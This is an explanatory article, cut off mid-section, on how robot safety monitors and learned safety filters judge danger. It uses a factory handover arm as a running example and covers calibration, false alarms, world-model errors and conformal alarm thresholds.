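# How a robot should act when its own safety monitor may be miscalibrated

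## What is a safety monitor, and what does it mean for one to be miscalibrated?

A safety monitor is the part of a robot that judges whether its current state or next action is dangerous. Robots that work near people have one because the software that performs their tasks can't ensure safety by itself. That software is increasingly a neural network trained on examples, which tends to perform well on inputs that resemble its training data and unpredictably on others. When a command looks dangerous, the monitor switches the robot to a simpler behaviour, such as slowing down or stopping. But many monitors are themselves learned from data, and they rely on cameras that can fail because of glare or dirt. A robot may therefore have to act on a monitor reading that its designers or other sensors give it good reason to doubt.

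The example used throughout is a mobile arm that drives between a factory's parts store and its assembly stations, where it hands brackets and housings to workers. Its camera feeds a person detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person in the image and gives each box a score. Real systems come close to this. In experiments reported in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and released it there.

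The arm's software has three parts: a task policy that proposes actions to do the job but doesn't guarantee safety, a safety monitor that checks those actions, and a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor rejects one. The monitor, the fallback policy and the rule for switching between the two policies together make up a safety filter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, found this structure in a wide range of methods that control theorists and machine-learning researchers had developed separately, and a recent tutorial, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), still defines a filter the same way. The structure is attractive because engineers can design the filter without knowing the task, and the task policy without worrying about safety. A perfect filter would override only the actions that would make a failure unavoidable, but Hsu and colleagues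 acknowledge that this is too hard to compute for most real robots, so working filters approximate it.

### One control cycle

Suppose the arm is holding a bracket out towards a worker (the figures here are invented). The detector draws one box on a camera image, with a score of 0.9, and the robot's software combines the box with a distance measurement to estimate where the worker's hand and body are. The task policy proposes to move the gripper four centimetres towards the hand. The monitor uses the estimated positions and the proposed motion to compute a 2% risk that going ahead will lead to harm. The switching rule compares this with a threshold of 5%, and since 2% is lower, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If the risk had been 8%, the fallback policy would have supplied the command instead. The arm moves, and the cycle repeats with a new camera image.

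In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, the filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses the fallback policy only if it finds none. Some monitors output a safety value instead of a probability. This number measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Both kinds of monitor predict future danger. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Similarly, a robot arm half a metre from a worker may already be moving too fast to avoid hitting them.

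### Calibration

A monitor is calibrated if its numbers match frequencies. Take all the checks to which it assigns a 5% risk. If 5% of them turn out dangerous, and the same agreement holds at 1%, at 20% and at every other value, the monitor is calibrated:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{stated risk} = r) = r \quad \text{for every } r.$$

A monitor is miscalibrated when its stated risk differs systematically from how often harm follows. A single outcome is almost no evidence of this. Valentin (2026) notes in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that even an ideal weather forecaster will occasionally be far off. Likewise, if the arm bumps a worker after a 2% reading, the reading may still have been right. Even a hundred checks provide little evidence. If a perfectly calibrated monitor assigns a 5% risk to each of a hundred independent checks, the number of dangerous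 cases will fall anywhere from one to ten about 98% of the time.

A monitor can be calibrated without being certain. Suppose steam from a parts washer drifts across the arm's view, and the situation is dangerous in 30 of every 100 checks made in the steam. A monitor that assigns a 30% chance of danger to those checks is uncertain but calibrated, and the robot can slow down whenever the number is high. A monitor that assigns them 1% is confidently wrong. Its output would be the same on a clear, empty floor, so the robot can't tell from the number that it should slow down.

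Valentin gives the example of a robot near a cliff, with a position estimate of 1.5 metres and a variance of 0.3 square metres. If 1.5 metres is the distance to the edge, that estimate implies about a 0.3% chance that the robot is already over it. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, the chance is nearer 9%. For this reason, Valentin offers tests that reject overconfident forecasts but pass cautious ones. Overconfidence is also the worse error for the handover arm, but excess caution still matters, because a monitor that overstates risk will keep interrupting the work.

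A well-calibrated monitor can also be unable to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. If people are in danger in one check out of a thousand, a monitor that outputs 0.1% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites earlier work on foggy street scenes in which adjusting a detector's scores improved its calibration, but fog still made it worse at locating objects.

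The arm's control cycle uses two numbers that are easy to confuse. The detector gives a score to each box it draws, and the monitor gives a risk to each check. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, defines a detector as calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. If the detector draws no box around a worker, there is no score to count against its calibration, but the monitor will still report a low risk for that check. A well-calibrated detector can therefore feed a badly miscalibrated monitor. Detectors are also often poorly calibrated themselves. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a paper on infrared person detection, traces the modern literature on calibration to a finding by Guo and colleagues that deep networks are systematically overconfident.

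### Missed hazards, false alarms and the threshold

A safety monitor can miss a hazard by passing a real danger as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe situation as dangerous. Lowering the alarm threshold from 5% to 1% lets the monitor catch some hazards it would have missed, but also causes more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

Taylor and colleagues measured this trade-off on road images, using a standard object detector that they did not retrain. They set a score threshold on clear-day images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28–36% at night. Thresholds set separately for night images brought the miss rate back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A robot arm that treated every such detection as a person would hardly move, although these counts come from road scenes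 and do not measure robot stops.

The new threshold did not change the scores. Suppose the arm's monitor assigns a 1% risk to both well-lit checks, where that is correct, and badly lit ones, where the true risk is 10%. A 5% threshold passes both groups, and a 1% threshold stops both. No threshold can separate them, because the monitor gives both the same score.

Miscalibration also spoils the reasoning by which designers choose a threshold. Taylor and colleagues start from a preference, λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, discarding it costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p. The cheaper choice is to keep it whenever

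$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

A user who would accept 19 false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a probability of at least 5%. But if the detector assigns a probability of 1% to boxes that contain real objects 10% of the time, this rule discards boxes the user would want to keep.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that a person is in danger in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that the detector catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Over 100,000 checks:

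| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 4.7%. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, has p for how common the danger is, TPR for the share of dangers caught and FPR for the share of safe cases flagged:

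$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half its alarms to be real, the detector in the example would have to falsely flag only about 0.1% of safe checks, down from 2%. Road safety research has long used this argument. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applied it to collision warnings for drivers.

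The monitor can be well calibrated even though most of its alarms are false. If it assigns a 4.7% risk to each alarm, it is calibrated, because 4.7% of its alarms are real; if it assigned 90%, it would be miscalibrated. Its alarms are still informative, since an alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 4.7%, while silence lowers it to about 0.001%.

False alarms can slow down both operators and robots. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and operators who then get repeated false alarms come to distrust the system and respond more slowly. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to study when it is worthwhile to stop and reset a robot arm after an alarm. The arms were controlled by neural networks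 that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Even an ideal detector, which spotted every failing attempt immediately, could raise false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before the needless resets used up the time saved. This calculation counts time and resets but not injuries, so a designer who gives heavy weight to the risk of hitting a worker should tolerate many more false alarms than that.

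### Where miscalibration comes from

The most obvious cause is too little data, especially too few failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the monitors for a physical robot's stove task were trained on at most 11 failures. The best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of the 11 and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Its detection rate was 73%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. A factory can't easily collect more failures, because that would mean letting a robot arm hit workers. Ordinary operation doesn't supply the missing data either. When the fallback policy takes over, no one finds out what the proposed action would have done, and Taylor and colleagues point out that a failure to detect a person leaves no trace at run time.

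Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a component was trained or calibrated and the conditions it now operates in. The night-time images above are one case. Clothing may be another, which matters in a factory where people wear reflective vests. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. Two of the cars never slowed when the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips at the joints, although both slowed for plain black clothing under some lighting. The third avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the two cars failed. They suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, and that the standard test mannequins may encourage narrow designs. They recorded braking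 but not the detectors' internal scores, and did not test the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear. The motoring association AAA later tested such clothing, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports effects that ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Sensors can also be blocked, or their data can be out of date. Since 2021 Tesla has monitored the sensors themselves, using a system that detects when its cars' cameras have poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes crashes in glare and airborne obscurants in which that system did not detect the poor visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. By Tesla's own analysis, an updated version might have made a difference in three of nine incidents. These are concerns rather than a final finding, because NHTSA's *Information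 Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the investigation was still running in July. The handover arm can have the same problems. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot's reach may hide an object from its own camera, and that a target can be out of date before the robot moves. A worker walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a risk computed from an image that old is based on a position the worker has already left.

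Finally, a monitor can miss hazards that nobody specified. Hsu and colleagues say that a safety filter guards against "a specified class" of failures, and Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise. Suppose the arm offers a bracket with its sharp edge towards the worker's palm. The detector finds the worker, the distance is right, the speed is low, and the monitor correctly computes a small risk of collision, but the edge still cuts the worker. Training the detector on more images of people would not help, because the monitor has no input for sharpness. Engineers can add such hazards once they have thought of them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) does this for a danger that depends on where a carried object sits relative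 to two battery terminals, though safety margins chosen for one object may need retuning for another.

### What the robot can do with a doubtful reading

The robot can act on the monitor's output as it stands, or act more or less cautiously than the output indicates. Acting on the output would be fine if the robot knew that the monitor's assumptions still held. Borquez and Fisac (2026) say in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* that it generally can't know this. They simulated a racing car whose filter assumed a certain tyre grip, then cut the grip by more than 40% without changing the filter. With a permissive filter, which let it run close to the limit, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With a conservative filter, it completed all 60. At the expected grip, the car didn't crash with either filter, and it took 31.4 seconds a lap with the conservative filter and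 30.4 with the permissive one.

Extra caution slowed the robot by only one second in thirty on that track. It causes more trouble when the monitor overestimates danger. If the arm's detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker, the arm may stand holding a bracket until someone moves the coat. To deliver the part sooner, it would have to act less cautiously than the monitor's output calls for. But during the control cycle, the robot may be unable to tell this false detection from a correct one.

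## How do learned safety filters judge danger, and where do they go wrong?

A safety monitor's number is a forecast, and on many recent robots it comes from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward.

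### Why put a filter around a learned policy?

A learned policy that loses reward for dangerous actions may still take them if they make success more likely. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones, with a penalty for toppling a red block. Even after they tuned the penalty, the arm toppled a red block in 36% of 50 test runs. Capping the expected amount of harm has a similar flaw. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can keep average harm under the cap and still fail catastrophically on rare runs.

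A filter prevents a robot from trading safety for reward, because it overrides a dangerous action however much reward the action would bring. Oh and colleagues also proved that a policy trained with a perfect filter, one that never intervenes needlessly, can in the long run earn as much as the best policy that never fails. Learned filters vary in how close they come to that limit.

### The safety value

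The calculation starts from a margin, l(z), where z is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The margin is negative once a failure has happened and positive otherwise. For the handover arm, it could be the distance between the gripper and the nearest hand, minus the smallest distance the designers allow.

The margin describes only the present. To judge the future, pick a policy, follow the robot forward in time and write down the lowest margin it ever reaches. The safety value is that lowest margin under the policy that keeps it as high as possible:

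$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{policies}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; l(z_t).$$

If this number is negative, every policy ends in failure.

Nobody can check every policy over an endless future, but the problem splits into one step and the rest. The lowest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next step on, whichever is smaller. The robot can't change the margin now. It can choose the action that leads to the best next state, and the best it can achieve from there is, by definition, the safety value of that state. So

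$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_{a} V(z') \right\},$$

where z′ is the state that follows z after action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, which lets ten good seconds compensate for one bad one. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment, and nothing that happens later can cancel it.

To decide whether to intervene, the filter predicts the state z′ that the task policy's proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and picks the action with the highest safety value. In theory ε can be zero, but practitioners usually set it higher to allow for numerical error and delay. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in their block simulation and 0.3 on a physical arm.

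### Three states worked by hand

Suppose the handover arm can be in three states. In Clear, it is at rest, well away from the worker. In Fast, it is moving towards the worker too quickly to stop in time. In Contact, it has hit the worker, and the calculation treats this state as permanent.

| State | Margin | If it brakes | If it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | Clear | Fast |
| Fast | 1 | Contact | Contact |
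| Contact | −1 | Contact | Contact |

Contact has a safety value of −1. Both actions in Fast lead to Contact, so V(Fast) = min{1, −1} = −1, although the arm hasn't touched anyone yet. In Clear the arm can brake indefinitely and keep its margin of 2, so V(Clear) = 2. When the task policy proposes to approach, the filter computes a value of −1 for the next state and brakes instead. A monitor that checked only the next state's margin would measure +1 and allow the approach.

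The same gap appeared in the block simulation. In one run where the arm knocked over the red blocks, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the failure classifier flagged only the image at step 28, when they were down.

There is a catch in the equation for Clear. V(Clear) appears on both sides of it, and 2 is a solution, but so is every other number from −1 to 2. By hand one can start from the margins and work backwards, which gives the right answer. A learning algorithm that starts from arbitrary guesses could settle on a wrong one. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

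$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\, l(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_{a} V(z') \right\}.$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) attributes this form to Fisac and colleagues and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. Each application of the formula now shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size, so there is only one solution. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning is guaranteed to converge because of this property.

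The discount makes danger look milder the further off it is. With γ = 0.9, V(Clear) is still 2, but V(Fast) rises from −1 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. If a collision is certain in n steps and the margin stays at 1 until then, the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when the collision is seven steps away, so a filter with ε = 0 would pass a doomed state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value first becomes positive at 69 steps. At 15 decisions a second, the rate of Nakamura and colleagues' physical arm, seven steps take about half a second and 69 take 4.6 seconds. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, and a positive ε offsets part of it. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops a discounted recursion meant to keep the original boundary between safe and doomed states.

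### Shields and rollout monitors

A shield is a list of permitted actions, computed in advance. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a shield under perfect perception as a map from each true state to the actions the robot may take there. For the handover arm, an engineer could divide the factory floor into cells and record which moves are allowed for every combination of arm position and worker position.

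This requires a simplified model of the surroundings that has a manageable number of states and includes every danger that can occur. The robot must also know which state it is in. If the person detector places a worker two cells from where she is standing, the shield returns the permitted actions for the wrong situation, and a proof that the shield is correct doesn't protect her. Even with perfect perception, the robot can get stuck, because, as *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes, it can reach states where the shield permits no action.

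A rollout monitor checks actions during operation. In each control cycle, it simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and checks whether the simulated robot reaches a known safe state without failing on the way. For the arm, that state could be standing still with nobody in reach. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy, which passed the same check in an earlier cycle.

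Hsu and colleagues call the basic version model predictive shielding and say it assumes an accurate model of how the robot and its surroundings move, a fallback policy, and a set of end states in which that policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the fallback can only brake gently, for example, the monitor rejects many harmless actions because they lead to states from which the fallback can't stop the robot in time.

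*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout monitor for work close to people, including a task where an arm takes blocks from a moving hand. Given limits on measurement error, sensor delay, and human speed and acceleration, the monitor computes every place that the robot and the person could reach, rather than simulating a single future. It then verifies the intended motion followed by a stop. If the verification fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed. The guarantee holds only when the actual errors, delays and human movements stay within those limits. A three-centimetre error in the estimated position of a worker's hand may well fall within them, but they don't cover a worker whom the detector missed altogether, because there is no estimated position to apply them to.

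### Where these designs came from

The oldest of them is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Simplex pairs an advanced controller with a plain baseline controller, and engineers certify the baseline and the switch between the two in advance. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, the switch also returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable. Auto GCAS, an example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), uses the idea to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, then showed that checks during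 operation can replace the advance proof that the baseline is safe. A neural network can therefore serve as the fallback, which brings Simplex close to a rollout monitor.

Control barrier functions came from control theory. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and colleagues with the first version and Ames and colleagues with its refinement. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region, and the filter limits how fast the function's value may fall, so the robot slows as it nears the edge. This gives small, smooth corrections, whereas switching between two policies can make a robot jerk back and forth at the boundary. It is difficult to find a valid function for a complicated robot.

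*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shielding to reinforcement learning. It builds the shield automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. Wabersich and colleagues introduced predictive safety filters, which search in each cycle for a short plan that ends in a safe state and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one.

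Most of these methods need a written model of the dynamics and a good measurement of the state. Even with both, computing the safety value exactly on a grid works for at most about six continuous variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, and a camera image has thousands.

### The basic latent safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by learning the missing parts. Their filter uses a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe after an action. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state, and the rest of the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on images of safe and failed situations supplies the margin l(z). Reinforcement learning then finds the safety value and the fallback policy using the world model's predictions, without further trials on the robot. The filter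 can therefore cover hazards that nobody knows how to write as an equation, such as sweets spilling from an open bag.

The researchers first tested the latent filter on a simulated car for which they could also compute the exact answer. It wrongly labelled 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. In the block simulation, it reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm finished its task in every run without a toppled block. A rival filter that learned the probability of failure was much harder to tune. Lowering its risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block only from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%. On a physical arm with a deliberately poor task policy, the latent filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, based on 15 runs with the filter and 15 without.

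These are real improvements, but one toppled block in five runs would be far too high a failure rate for a factory if each failure could injure a person. Nakamura and colleagues say that such a filter can guarantee avoiding failure only "in its representation of the world".

### When the world model is wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how that representation can fail in a toy problem where a simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The world model's training data contained no case of the car entering the rectangle. When given actions that drove the car into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. A safety value learned from such predictions treats driving into the rectangle as harmless.

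In the three-state example, suppose the world model wrongly predicts that braking from Fast leads back to Clear. Then V(Fast) = min{1, 2} = 1, and this one error is enough to make the filter let the arm approach the worker. Because the recursion always takes the action with the highest predicted value, it tends to select actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A prediction that is too pessimistic often does no harm, because the robot can choose another action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same tendency and adds that errors can accumulate over long predictions.

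Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's training data, the filter labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

On a harder task, Seo and colleagues had a simulated arm pull the middle block from a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter and in 30% with the basic latent filter. Filters that estimate their own error did better. The lowest failure rate was 18%, but the filter that achieved it also left more than a quarter of runs unfinished.

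The world can also change after training. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The basic filter let the car collide because it travelled further in each step than the model predicted. In a second experiment, the basic filter failed without any such change. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data included 1,286 failures, which gave plenty of examples of falling vases, but the filter stepped in only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Its world model was wrong about when recovery became impossible.

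### When the camera sees the hazard but the filter does not use it

An encoder discards some of the information in its input, which may include the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball that rolls through a simulated maze containing one movable block, which was visible in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model failed to distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116.

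This did not show up in the filter's overall miss rate. The researchers had set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most hazards in the maze were walls, which never move, so the filter could predict them from the ball's position and speed alone. The handover arm could have the same problem. If most of its recorded near-collisions involve benches and racks, a low overall miss rate is weak evidence that it rarely misses a worker's hand.

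The filter also refused 30.2% of safe actions. With it, the ball reached 39% of the goals it could have reached, compared with 72% with no filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels did much better. Its filter told 86% of the pairs apart, accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16.1% of safe actions. In the driving test, the ball reached as many goals with a version of that filter as with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they show that the images contained the needed information.

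### When the camera cannot see the hazard

A better encoder can't recover information the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two problems this causes. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is violating a safety limit now. The handover arm would have this problem if it offered a housing straight from a hot wash, since an ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but can't foresee it. The arm would detect a dropped bracket on the floor, but might not be able to tell beforehand whether the worker had a firm grip.

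One experiment on the estimation gap used a physical robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not to exceed 72°C. The researchers trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded lifts. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to intervene. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of them.

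Surprisingly, the colour-only filter often raised the alarm before the wax overheated. Its fallback policy then left the pan where it was, because it had learned inside the same world model, which wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. An inaccurate world model can therefore cause errors in both the alarm and the response.

A simple classifier on the colour images judged correctly in 87% of cases whether the wax was too hot, but that figure was inflated because most cases were safe. With safe and unsafe cases weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for infrared. They then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model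 still couldn't measure the heat, so its filter intervened earlier than the infrared filter and at more variable temperatures.

To study the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and counted more than five spilled grains as a failure. They trained two world models on 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. One used only camera images, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They then let the arm pour from a filled bottle 50 times. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the short action sequences that caused one, while the model with touch made that mistake once.

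The camera-only model couldn't tell full bottles from empty ones, and every bottle in this test was full, so some underestimation of the spill risk was expected. But its estimates were too low even allowing for that. If half of all bottles are full, a calibrated model should give roughly a 50% chance of a spill for a tilt that would spill rice from any full bottle.

Kim and colleagues compensated by moving the alarm threshold. They set it from the 50 recorded spills using conformal prediction, a method that uses past data to keep a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate, here about 12%. The camera-only filter then had to reject any action with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow risks of up to 24%. With full bottles, the arm spilled rice in 14% of trials under either filter. With empty bottles, where every pour was harmless, the arm poured in 60%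 of trials with the touch sensor and 18% without it.

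## How is an alarm threshold calibrated, and when does the guarantee lapse?

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold from 50 recorded spills. The method works with any monitor, even a badly miscalibrated one, but on many robots its guarantee covers false alarms and not missed hazards.

### The procedure

Suppose engineers record 100 handovers in which nothing went wrong. They score each one by the highest risk the monitor reported during the run. They want at most 5% of such runs to trigger a false alarm, so they set the threshold at the 96th-lowest score. If that score is 0.12, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 0.12.

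Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general rule. With n scores and a permitted error rate α, take the score whose rank is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The rule uses 101 because the next run counts too. If it is a run of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. In 96 of those places it is no higher than the 96th recorded score, so the chance of no alarm is 96/101, or 95.05%. The 95th score would give only 94.06%.

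A stricter guarantee requires more data. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999. With 18 runs and a 5% rate, the rule sets the threshold at the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the only valid threshold is one that never triggers an alarm.

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the monitor's scores are random noise. Such a monitor would keep its false alarms to about 5% of harmless runs, but it would also catch only about 5% of the dangerous ones.

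### What the guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 100 runs the engineers might have recorded. They have only one set, and its threshold may be better or worse than average. About nine sets in ten will give a true false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%, calculated from Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes.

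The guarantee is also an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine predictions that are always right for one group, which makes up 90% of a population, and always wrong for the other 10%. The overall success rate is 90%, as promised. In the factory, all the false alarms could fall on the 5% of handovers that take place in steam from the parts washer, and the arm would stop at every one. No method can guarantee the rate for every situation separately without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for a few groups named in advance, such as day and night shifts, if they have enough runs from each. Even then, the guarantee doesn't give the probability that the arm's current reading is right.

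### Exchangeability

The ranking argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that someone who saw all 101 scores in shuffled order could do no better than chance at guessing which one was new. If the engineers recorded by day and the arm now works at night, a high score is more likely to be the new one, so the argument fails.

Successive moments within a run aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before, so the engineers took one score per run. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens when conditions change. If no event's probability has changed by more than ε, the guaranteed success rate drops from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε. The paper does not estimate ε for its own system, and ε would be hard to estimate in a factory.

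A safety filter can break exchangeability by intervening. Suppose the engineers recorded 100 runs with an alarm threshold of 0.20, then used those runs to lower it to 0.12. The arm now slows down earlier, so workers who used to wait may lean in to take the part, putting their hands at distances that the recorded runs hardly contain.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) collected runs with a filter that switched to its fallback policy when the predicted safety value fell to zero. They measured how far the learned value overstated the safety that the fallback achieved, and made the filter switch earlier by that amount. They acknowledge that the adjusted filter could meet different states from those in the calibration data. They therefore calibrate again on fresh runs with the final filter, scoring each run by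 the smallest safety margin it reached. Engineers can use this second calibration only to assess the filter. If they used the result to move the threshold again, the runs would change and they would need another fresh set.

### Calibration on successful runs only

The threshold in the example limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because all 100 handovers used to calculate it were harmless.

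Many recent failure detectors for robot arms have this property. Their designers avoid failure data because failures are dangerous to stage and too varied to list. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compute two scores, one for how unfamiliar the camera images are and one for how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. The detector raises an alarm when both exceed their thresholds. In one version, the threshold γ for a score η comes from the peaks that the score reached in M successful runs:

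$$\gamma = (1-\delta)\text{-quantile of } \left\{ \max_t \eta_t^{(1)}, \ldots, \max_t \eta_t^{(M)} \right\}.$$

The guarantee is then

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{the run is successful}) \le \delta.$$

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, use a threshold that changes during the run,

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q_\alpha,$$

where μ follows the usual course of the risk score over time and q is a safety margin. They calculate the threshold from successful calibration runs as well.

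Neither formula contains a term for failed runs. Suppose monitors A and B give identical readings on harmless handovers, so both get a threshold of 0.12. Before each collision, A's reading rises to 0.9 while B's stays at 0.05, so A catches every collision and B catches none. Both still have the same 5% guarantee. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their result concerns "successes as such, not failures".

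They also measured what happened to the failures. Across five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, they compared three ways of setting the thresholds:

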